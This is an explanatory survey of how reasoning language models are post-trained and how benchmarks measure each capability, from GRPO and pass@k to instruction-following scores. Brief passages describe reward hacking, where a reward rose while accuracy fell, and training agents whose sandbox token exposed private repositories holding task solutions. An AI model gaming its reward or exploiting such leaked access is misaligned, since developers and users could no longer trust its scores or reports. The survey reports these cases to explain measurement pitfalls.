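# Capabilities targeted in the post-training of reasoning language models, and how they are measured

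## Post-training and the capabilities it aims at

Post-training is the last stage of building a language model, the kind of software behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains the model to predict text, which gives it wide knowledge but no settled way of behaving. Post-training then teaches it to work through problems, follow instructions, answer in ways people like, decline some requests and use tools such as a search engine or a command line. Many current models are reasoning models, which have learned in post-training to write a long stretch of intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Anyone who sets targets for post-training, or judges a developer's claim to have met them, needs to know what signal the developer used to train each capability and what test measured the result. People easily confuse the signal with the test, partly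 because the same code can provide both.

### From predicting text to solving problems

In pre-training, a model processes an enormous body of text. At each point, training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more likely. A token is a word or part of a word. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the text as the whole web or a large part of it, plus code, books and academic papers. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, a 2026 model, was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, according to the technical report of the same name. Mid-training continues the same process on a smaller, more selective body of text, with more mathematics, code and long documents. If the resulting model is asked for 17 × 24, it may give the product, or it may write another question as if continuing a worksheet, because its training text contains both kinds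 of continuation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses collected by the developer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes SFT for reasoning as training on examples that each contain a question, an expert's reasoning and a final answer. Training raises the probability of each token in that reasoning and answer. A demonstration for 17 × 24 might be: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408. The model is still predicting text, but the developer has chosen text that shows the desired behaviour.

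Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstration. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reduce it to a loop: sample responses to a prompt, score them, and adjust the parameters so that higher-scoring responses become likelier. Suppose the developer has the question and the number 408, and no worked solution. The model makes eight rollouts, meaning eight complete attempts. Three end in 408. The other five slip somewhere; one adds 340 and 68 and gets 398. A program compares each final answer with 408 and returns a score $R_i$ of 1 or 0. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then rates each rollout against its own group:

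$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes the tokens of the three correct rollouts somewhat more likely and those of the five wrong ones somewhat less likely. When the model sees this problem again, it should reach 408 more than three times in eight.

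This method is crude. Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so an attempt that reached 408 through two errors that cancelled out gets the same +1.29 as one with no errors, and the correct first line of a failed attempt is penalized along with the rest. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, or all eight fail, their rewards have no spread and the model learns nothing from them. Microsoft AI therefore samples up to 128 rollouts per problem and trains only on problems that the current model solves between 10% and 80% of the time.

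A model cannot earn a reward for an answer it never samples. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that produced it in about 3.5% of attempts before training learned to do so reliably after about 40 steps without progress, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. They also found that a model can learn behaviour it almost never showed before if the reward rises as the output gets closer to the target. They used toy tasks so that they could measure these probabilities exactly.

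Researchers still disagree about whether RL at full scale adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and it may well do both. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, tracked two figures for a model being trained on office tasks: pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 does. Pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was greater reliability on tasks the model could already do occasionally. But the share of tasks it failed in all 32 attempts also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%, which is hard to attribute to reliability alone. These figures were all measured on the training tasks themselves.

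SFT usually precedes RL, but developers can choose a different order. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer of the DeepSeek-V4 models, uses the usual order. Microsoft started RL from a model that had not been trained on reasoning demonstrations, and the Institute of Foundation Models ran RL first, then used SFT to address the remaining gaps.

RL for language models first used scores based on human judgments and later used scores computed by programs. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI taught a language model to follow instructions by having people rank its responses, training a second model (a reward model) to predict those rankings, and using RL to raise the predicted score. OpenAI's o1 (2024) introduced long chains of thought, and its accuracy depended on how much it reasoned. In 2025 DeepSeek-R1 showed openly that RL on problems with checkable answers could produce such reasoning. *Agentic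 Large Language Models* (2026) credits DeepSeek's method with reducing the need for supervised data. Developers have since applied RL to agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they train a model to decide when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results. The older methods are still in use, and a released model generally needs SFT, preference tuning and RL scored by a program. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL scored by a program teaches judgment.

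### Six families of capability

Reasoning here means reaching a correct conclusion through several dependent steps. Developers train and test it on mathematics, science and self-contained programming problems, where they can check the result against a known answer or by running the code. Instruction and format following means meeting explicit constraints from the user ("use fewer than ten words") or from the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before any conversation. Control of reasoning effort means using few tokens on easy questions and many on hard ones, and respecting the user's chosen setting.

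Human preference covers qualities that matter when no single answer is correct, such as tone, layout, completeness and directness. Refusals and honesty are grouped together because a model can err in two directions on each. It can help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one that resembles it, and it can state a falsehood confidently or hedge on a question it can answer correctly. Agentic skill means finishing a task over many steps by calling tools and responding to their output. Writing one function for a programming contest counts as reasoning, while finding and fixing a bug in a 500-file project counts as agentic skill.

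| Capability | Usual training signal | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The final answer matches a known one, or the code passes test cases | AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition with whole-number answers |
| Instruction and format following | A program checks each constraint; an AI judge takes those that no program can check | IFBench, 300 prompts with checkable constraints |
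| Control of reasoning effort | A penalty on length, with a different strength for each effort setting | One ordinary benchmark at every setting, with the score set against tokens used |
| Human preference | A reward model trained on human ratings, or an AI judge with a rubric | People compare two models' answers side by side |
| Refusals and honesty | AI judges mark policy violations, needless refusals and confident errors | AIR-Bench for safety; AA-Omniscience for factual accuracy and abstention |
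| Agentic skill | Software tests pass, or a database reaches the right state | SWE-bench Pro, which sets repairs in real code repositories |

An AI judge is a language model that grades a response, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

### Three ways to check an output

In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) group the signals in the table into three kinds of check. They sort training data mainly by what does the checking rather than by subject, because they think the check defines what a model can learn from an example.

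A program can check the output directly by extracting the final answer, such as "408", and comparing it with the reference answer, by running a function on test inputs, or by verifying a formal proof. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time. However, rule-based checkers can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning before it is sound. Li and colleagues conclude that whether an answer counts as correct depends on the checker, and they want developers to report which version they used and how it extracts the answer.

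To judge an agent's work, a grader should inspect the state of the environment afterwards. Microsoft builds software tasks from real repositories, each frozen just before a programmer fixed a bug. When the model stops, a grader runs the project's tests. The tests that the original fix repaired must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. The model's own account of its work does not affect the grade. Such a check can miss how the environment reached the right state. Engineers at the Institute of Foundation Models gave the training sandboxes a GitHub access token that, by an oversight, opened the Institute's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. Li and colleagues separately warn that developers who keep only clean, successful transcripts for SFT discard the failed commands and recoveries that show which actions mattered.

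Medical advice and essays have no reference answer to match and no final state to check, so a person or a model has to judge them, and the result depends partly on the judge. If the judge's prompt and rubric are not published, readers cannot tell whether an apparent gain in quality is only a better fit to that judge's preferences. A judge may also miss problems it was not asked to assess. In an audit of training rollouts, Microsoft AI found that 87.8% of the responses that broke its safety policy still scored 3 or more out of 5 from the reward model that rates general quality. It now gives any response that breaks the policy the minimum reward, whatever its other scores.

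The subject of a task doesn't reliably indicate how a developer checked the answers. The Institute scores its reasoning specialist with rules on coding and logic puzzles, but backs up the rules with an AI judge in mathematics and science. Developers also sometimes rewrite tasks to make them easier to check. A third of the problems in Microsoft's main science and mathematics set began as proofs, which the company rewrote as questions with a final answer because proofs are hard to verify without a stronger judge. A model can therefore train on a lot of material drawn from proofs without being scored on a proof.

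### Why a reward is not a benchmark

A training reward has to distinguish better from worse attempts by one model at one point in training, while a benchmark has to compare different models, or the same model months apart, on one scale. These purposes favor different design choices even when the checking code is identical.

The Institute of Foundation Models trains its instruction-following specialist partly on prompts with one to five constraints each, and scores the responses with the checkers from IFBench and its predecessor, IFEval. The training reward is the share of constraints met, judged leniently to allow for stray formatting. In the IFBench results the Institute reports, a response counts only if it meets every constraint on a strict reading. A response that meets four of five constraints therefore scores 0.8 in training and 0 on the benchmark. Partial credit lets the model learn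 from imperfect attempts, but only the strict score matters to a user whose software breaks on malformed output. Because the two rules differ, the strict score could not be read from the reward curve. It rose from 53.0% to 60.7% under the specialist's training.

The pool of problems also changes during training. Microsoft's filter drops a problem once the model solves it more than 80% of the time, so the average reward can stay level while the model improves. The reward that RL maximises also usually includes more than the task score. For the Institute's office-work specialist model, it included penalties for malformed tool calls. The full reward rose by 21 points over training while the task score rose by 11, so about half of the apparent progress came from the model learning to avoid penalties.

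The main difference is that training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior that exploits the checker's mistakes. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. It can also inflate results on a benchmark that uses the same checker as the reward, since a habit the checker wrongly rewards in training will also score well in the test. The IFBench gain is therefore better evidence about the kind of constraints these checkers can detect than about following instructions in general.

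### What three developers chose to train

Microsoft, DeepSeek and the Institute of Foundation Models each make copies of one model, train every copy on a single group of capabilities, and later combine these specialist models into the model they release. The three developers group the capabilities differently.

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1. One covers science, mathematics and competitive programming; another covers software engineering and general tool use; the third covers helpfulness and safety. The third specialist's training includes human preference, instruction following, refusals, honesty and style, which are scored by a mixture of reward models, AI judges and programs. Reasoning effort has no specialist. Instead, the shared reward recipe includes a length penalty, which weakens on problems the model finds hard. Microsoft AI also built no training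 environments aimed at work in a computer terminal, and this probably affects the model's results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs in real repositories, MAI-Thinking-1 scores 73.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 80.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests terminal work, the scores are 46.0% and 67.9%. The companies ran these tests on their own set-ups, so the exact margins deserve little weight, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain why the gap is about three times as large on terminal work.

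DeepSeek draws on more than ten specialists for V4, in domains such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following. It is the only one of the three that also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with a different length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) for each of the three modes it offers users. DeepSeek also targets human preference. For tasks that are hard to verify, it has the model grade responses against rubrics, and it trains that grading ability by RL at the same time. It is less clear where refusals fit in, because safety is not among the four named domains, and the report's main comparison tables, which run from general knowledge to agentic tasks, contain no refusal or safety score. DeepSeek's larger number of specialists therefore does not necessarily mean wider coverage than Microsoft's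 three.

For the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, the Institute of Foundation Models chose five domains for specialist models: search, knowledge work (producing documents and spreadsheets in a sandbox), tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention (admitting ignorance). Three of the five are agentic. Unlike Microsoft, the institute has a specialist for search. It has none for general human preference, refusing harmful requests, or software engineering, although the reasoning specialist is trained on some short coding problems.

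A list of RL targets can mislead readers about which capabilities post-training improves, as the missing software specialist shows. The model scored 37.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before RL and 46.1% after the Institute merged the five specialists, none of which had trained on terminal tasks. The released version scored 70.2% after a final round of SFT, so most of the improvement came from a stage that the five RL domains do not describe. Safety may be a similar case, since the public data that the Institute converted into its training format includes about 175,000 safety examples.

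## Measuring reasoning in mathematics, science and code

Developers train and test reasoning on problems with checkable answers, which cover only part of what people usually mean by reasoning. Choosing between two research plans takes reasoning but has no reference answer, so training rewards and benchmarks leave it out. They also give full credit for a correct number that follows from a bad argument.

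### From textbook exercise to training signal

Microsoft AI trained the reasoning specialist for MAI-Thinking-1 on more than five million problems from textbooks, academic PDFs, forums, competition archives and vendors. Mathematics makes up 58.5% of them. Each item pairs a question with a reference answer, or a programming problem with a set of test cases. The grading code can use SymPy, a program that manipulates symbols, to check whether two algebraic answers are equivalent, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. An AI judge compares other answers with the reference. This lets the company use more kinds of question but makes grading somewhat less reliable. Li and colleagues warn that superficial cues in a response can sway such a judge.

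Many source problems need rewriting first. A model that guesses among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, and RL then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. The company therefore turns most multiple-choice questions into open ones, keeping a few so that the model stays familiar with the format. It also rewrites proof problems. To take an invented example, "Prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n²" might become "Find the sum of the first n odd numbers". A language model does the rewriting three times, and the company drops the problem if the versions disagree. Converting proofs has a drawback, because a model can work out 1, 4, 9, 16, spot the pattern and earn the full reward without proving anything.

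Four models of increasing strength attempt each problem several times to sort the problems by difficulty. During RL, the company's pass-rate filter sorts them again, starting with 16 rollouts per problem. The bounds are 5% and 80%, so at least one and at most 12 rollouts must succeed before the problem gets its full 128. The second filter is necessary because a problem's difficulty depends on the model. Li and colleagues point out that the same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful for another and trivial for a third. A developer's claim to have trained on "hard" data therefore means little unless the developer also reports the model, the number of rollouts and the checker that produced the pass rates.

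A problem that no model solves may be hard, or its answer key may be wrong. When the strongest of the four models rarely matches the reference, Microsoft AI shows a judge the reference and the model's most consistent answer, in random order. The company discards the problem if the judge prefers the model's answer and keeps it as a hard problem if the judge prefers the reference. This probably removes many wrong keys, but it relies on the judge for the problems that are hardest to judge. A plausible wrong answer could persuade the judge, and the company would then discard a good problem. If the model makes the same error as the key, the problem has a high pass rate and never reaches the judge.

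The 160,000 programming problems come with tests, time limits and memory limits. The company confirms that reference solutions pass all the tests, which catches tests that would reject a correct program. This check does not catch missing tests, so a program with an error that no test covers still earns the reward.

### Tests that have run out, and their replacements

Four benchmarks appear in most developers' reports. AIME, an American school competition, sets 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT is a harder student tournament organised at Harvard and MIT. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their dates, which lets testers pick problems newer than a model's training data. The comparison DeepSeek published with V4 shows that models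 have little room left to improve on these tests. The comparison also includes IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems with short answers), Apex (very hard competition problems) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many disciplines).

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Best of the other models compared |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 95.2% | 97.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
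| LiveCodeBench | 93.5% | 91.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 89.8% | 91.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Apex | 38.3% | 60.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| HLE, without tools | 37.7% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are better read as a lower bound for late 2026. On AIME, MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97.0% on the 2025 problems and 94.5% on the 2026 ones, a difference of less than one question. A test is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that the remaining gaps depend on a handful of questions, some of which may be faulty. AIME, HMMT, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench are all saturated for leading models, but they can still show that a small model is improving or that a training run has broken something.

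HLE stayed difficult for models only slightly longer. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Tools explain only part of the rise, since they added between 7 and 18 points in DeepSeek's comparison, depending on the model.

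The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued a refined 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models independently, uses it as one of the nine tests in its index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer each question once, without tools, and an AI judge decides whether the answer matches the reference answer. The company reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026. Half of the questions test knowledge rather than reasoning, so two models with the same total score could differ considerably in how well they reason.

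The index also includes 40 hard problems from CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Models attempt each problem five times, answering with a number, a formula or a Python function, and a central server grades the answers. Neither the index nor the company's list of additional evaluations includes AIME, HMMT, GPQA or LiveCodeBench. HLE and CritPt still separate models that score similarly on other tests. The Institute of Foundation Models' largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second among comparable open models on most agentic and coding tests, but the institute names HLE and CritPt as the model's main gap.

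All of these tests score only the answer, not the argument behind it. DeepSeek prompted V4-Pro, in its highest-effort mode, to support every answer with a rigorous proof, but the proof does not count towards the score on tests such as HMMT and IMOAnswerBench. In formal mathematics, the model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a lucky guess earns no credit. DeepSeek ran V4 on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, with access to the Lean compiler, a search engine for proof steps and up to 500 tool calls. In a second set-up, which used more compute, the model first wrote solutions in ordinary language, discarded those that failed its own checks, and passed the rest as guidance to an agent that wrote the Lean proof. This second system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam.

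So the formal version of an undergraduate competition is saturated too, at least for a developer willing to spend heavily. Formal tests remain useful because harder theorems are easy to find and grading needs no expert. But the checker does not verify that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, so a person has to check the translation separately. Most of the science in HLE and CritPt has no formal version.

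### One attempt and many attempts

Most published scores are pass@1. Testers sample n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and average c/n over all problems. For pass@k they could draw k attempts and see whether any is right, but the result would vary a lot from draw to draw. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, like most researchers, use an estimator that gets more out of the same samples:

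$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts every way of choosing k of the n attempts, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only failures. If three of eight attempts at a problem are correct, pass@1 is 3/8, or 37.5%. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, and 5 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 5/70, or about 93%. Substituting 3/8 for p in 1 − (1 − p)⁴ gives about 85%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average. The counting formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated sampling.

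The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts per problem the first still solves 50% and the second solves about 94%. That difference is very useful to someone who can check answers easily, such as a programmer with a good test suite, but not to someone who needs one reliable answer.

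Guessing also raises scores when k is large. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would find the correct answer to about 23% of AIME problems if given 256 attempts at each, and to about 64% if given 1,024.

### How DeepSeek turned programs into a Codeforces rating

Programming contests let researchers compare models with people. The website Codeforces gives contestants a chess-style rating based on their results, and DeepSeek estimated a rating for V4 from past contests.

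1. It collected 14 contests from the top division, held between May and November 2025, with 114 problems in total.
2. The model wrote 32 candidate programs for each problem.
3. For each problem DeepSeek drew 10 of the 32 at random, without replacement, and put them in a random order, as if the model had submitted them one after another.
4. A grader ran these submissions against tests that experts had written. If the first success came after two failures, the model received the median score of the people who had solved that problem after two failures.
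5. The scores for a contest added up to a total, which fixed the model's place among the human contestants. Codeforces's own formula turned that place into a rating.
6. DeepSeek took the expected rating over all possible draws and orders for each contest, then averaged the 14 results.

V4-Pro was rated 3206, against 3168 for GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek ranks it 23rd among human competitors. The procedure is more generous than pass@1. If 4 of the 32 candidates are correct, a single attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, but the estimator with n = 32, c = 4 and k = 10 gives about an 80% chance that a draw of ten contains a correct one. The model then receives only the penalty that people receive for failed submissions. Its speed does not matter, since it is assigned a typical human score however long it took. The procedure is harsher than a real contest in one respect, because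 people can revise a program after a rejection and these candidates were all written in advance. V4-Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 across 14 contests is too small to settle which model is better. The rating indicates that V4-Pro writes programs at the level of very strong contestants when it may submit ten of them, but it is not the result of a contest that the model entered.

### Does RL add ability or reliability?

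Pass@k results are the main evidence in a dispute over what RL does to a model. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

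They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, while it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL training, pass@1 nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On AIME 2024, a similar base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't teach it new ones. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they plotted.

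Guessing does not explain the result. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could answer by luck, which left 18, and the curves looked much the same. They also read the successful reasoning on the hardest remaining problems and found that the base model had at least one sound chain of thought on five of the six they could judge. The length of training is a more serious weakness. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps make about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Between steps 300 and 450, pass@1 rose by nine points on the training problems but only one on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell most steeply. Some of the lost coverage may therefore be overfitting, which a pool of millions of problems, like Microsoft's, would reduce. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger RL runs could overtake the base model.

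Even if the base model already has the ability, RL does more than make its most likely answers more frequent. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% through RL. Sharpening the base model's output, with a sampling method that favours responses it is already likely to produce, brought no consistent gain on AIME. They then had the base model write the responses, but inserted the RL model's token wherever the two models favoured different next tokens. These insertions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement (95% interval: 77% to 109%). Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, recovered 35% with no other intervention.

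The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once the RL model steered it at a few points with choices the base model would seldom have made. The mixture also kept more variety, and at 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the RL model. These results come from small models limited to 8,192 tokens per response. The "4%" figure also understates the influence of the borrowed tokens, because they changed everything written after them.

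In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) reply to Yue and colleagues by targeting problems that ordinary RL cannot learn from because every rollout fails. Cai and colleagues sampled each problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond the model's reach. They gave the model a stronger teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

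That recipe is practical, but it does not refute the original claim, because the new material came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's reasoning extends coverage. The experiment's new finding is that about 60 worked solutions, followed by RL, were enough to move a boundary that RL alone had not moved.

Mathematics and programming might be special cases, because base models have read so much of both. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, took the question to tasks that require several rounds of tool use, such as shopping on a simulated website. They compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, from 3 to 35 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with up to 128 attempts per task. Their measure of how much a model gains from retries is

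$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - M}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

where M is the average of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@(K − 1). The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128 it was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons.

This count is easy to misread, because the tax can be positive without any loss of coverage. For example, if post-training raises pass@1 from 20% to 60% and pass@2 from 36% to 66%, S(2) falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The tax is then positive, although the new model is better on both measures. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence. On the shopping tasks, with 128 attempts at each, post-training raised the share that Gemma 4 31B solved every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share the model never solved from 12.4% to 44%. The base model's coverage overtook the post-trained model's after about three attempts. At 4 billion parameters,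 the base model's coverage was still behind after 128.

Two features of the design favour the base models. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a helpful harness but did not use it with the post-trained models because it lowered their scores. In the main comparison, they also switched off the post-trained models' long reasoning, which post-training is partly meant to teach. The released models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the result cannot be attributed to RL specifically.

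A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of RL. Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with PPO, an older RL algorithm than GRPO. Pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made sampling more random on problems the model kept failing and less random on those it had mastered, pass@1 reached 61.1% and pass@128 was 69.7%. Much of the loss therefore came from how they ran RL, though the model still solved fewer puzzles within 128 attempts than it had before training.

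The evidence for expansion from RL alone is more limited here. Oh and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue that prolonged RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Results from the K2-Horizon specialist for office work also support this, since its pass@32 rose during RL, but only on the tasks it trained on. None of the controlled comparisons used a model close to the size of a leading one, and Microsoft AI runs RL for thousands of steps rather than 450.

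The disagreement is partly about what should count as a new ability. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two, a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly record a new ability, although ten million attempts before RL would have shown that the model could already solve it. For users, calling this a new ability is closer to the truth. At the scales tested so far, RL on a fixed set of problems mostly improves reliability and often reduces coverage somewhat, and the loss is smaller when developers vary the sampling or add a little teaching. A developer who makes a stronger claim for RL should publish pass@k at large k, before and after RL, on problems kept out of training.

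## Measuring instruction, format and system-prompt following

A reasoning benchmark accepts a correct answer in almost any form, but many users need a specific format. For example, a program that expects a table with five columns may fail if the model adds a sixth, even if the contents are accurate. Developers group several skills under "instruction following", and a model can be good at one and poor at another, so a claim about a model's instruction following means little until the developer names the test.

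### Four skills and their tests

The most basic skill is obeying a constraint that the user states, such as a word limit or a banned word. IFEval, published in 2023, was the first benchmark to measure this, according to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a later one. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types such as "no commas", and a short program checks every constraint. IFEval no longer distinguishes between good models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80%. They built the harder IFBench by adding 58 new types of constraint to 300 requests from real chatbot users. One type requires the response to contain two declarative sentences for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench at the time.

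No simple program can check whether a reply is encouraging or suits a ten-year-old. *AdvancedIF* (2025) includes such constraints. People wrote its prompts and a list of yes/no criteria for each, and an AI judge decides whether a response meets the criteria.

Producing a required format is a stricter skill, because another program often has to parse the response. A JSON schema, for example, lists the fields that a response must contain and the type of each. If a schema requires a whole number for "age", a validator rejects "forty" but accepts 400. Passing therefore shows that software can parse the response, but not that the contents are right. IFBench includes some format items, such as seven rows of comma-separated data under five given headings. For tool calls, developers often use BFCL v3. Its grader either compares the function name and arguments in each call with the expected ones,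 or runs the call and compares the result. The score also depends on choosing the right tool, so it only partly measures format.

Instruction following over many turns is harder to test because a response may break an instruction given several messages earlier. MultiChallenge uses conversations like this, and an AI judge grades the final reply in each one against a rubric written for that conversation.

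The last skill is ranking instructions that conflict. The platform's owner writes system instructions, a business building on the platform adds developer instructions, and the user types requests. If the system instructions require French and the user asks for English, a model that ranks system instructions above user requests stays in French. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists two tests in this area. IHEval sets system and user instructions against each other, and SysBench checks whether a model keeps to its system prompt throughout a conversation. Microsoft AI trains on such conflicts, but its published results contain no score on either test. Its IFBench score doesn't measure this skill, because IFBench contains no conflicts between system, developer and user instructions.

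| Skill | Sample item | Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints a program can check | Two declarative sentences for every question | IFBench | 69% | 50% |
| Constraints that need judgment | Keep the persona of a tour guide | AdvancedIF | 85% | 86% |
| Required format | Call a booking tool with a valid city and date | BFCL v3 | 72% | 76% |
| Instructions over many turns | Keep the British spelling requested five messages ago | MultiChallenge | 53% | 57% |
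| Conflicting instructions | Stay in French when the user asks for English | IHEval | No published score | No published score |

Only the first sample item comes from the test beside it; the others illustrate the type of item used. Microsoft AI ran both models, with Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort, so the comparison within each row is reasonably fair. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the tests are scored differently.

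### One set of responses, several scores

The same responses to IFEval can produce four different scores, depending partly on whether scoring is strict or loose. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions with the first or last line removed, or with the bold and italic markers removed. Suppose the user wants everything in lowercase and the model writes "Here is your summary:" on its own line above a lowercase summary. The response fails the strict check because of the capital H, but passes the loose one once the first line is removed. Loose scoring suits a human reader, who can skip that line, but not software that needs exact output.

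Evaluators also have to choose whether to count constraints or prompts. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint. Other benchmarks give these measures different names, such as soft and hard accuracy, or rubric-level and task-level scores. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, measured 82.0% at the constraint level and 76.2% at the prompt level for the same IFEval responses from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

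Papers report different types of instruction-following scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four IFEval scores, while *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) reports only the strict prompt-level score. Microsoft AI reports rubric-level scores on AdvancedIF, so the share of prompts on which MAI-Thinking-1 met every criterion must be lower than 85%.

The gap between the two levels grows with the number of constraints. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all three with probability

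$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of the time. To satisfy the whole prompt 90% of the time, it would need to meet each constraint about 96.5% of the time. Independence is an assumption, however. If the failures always fell on the same responses, the model would meet all three constraints 90% of the time, and if they never coincided, 70%.

In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues placed one to three constraints from IFBench in different messages of a conversation with four to ten user turns. They kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which removes impossible combinations. On average, the 14 models tested passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints met stayed between 33.4% and 40.1% regardless of the number, so the pass rate fell because models had more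 chances to miss a constraint, not because each constraint became harder.

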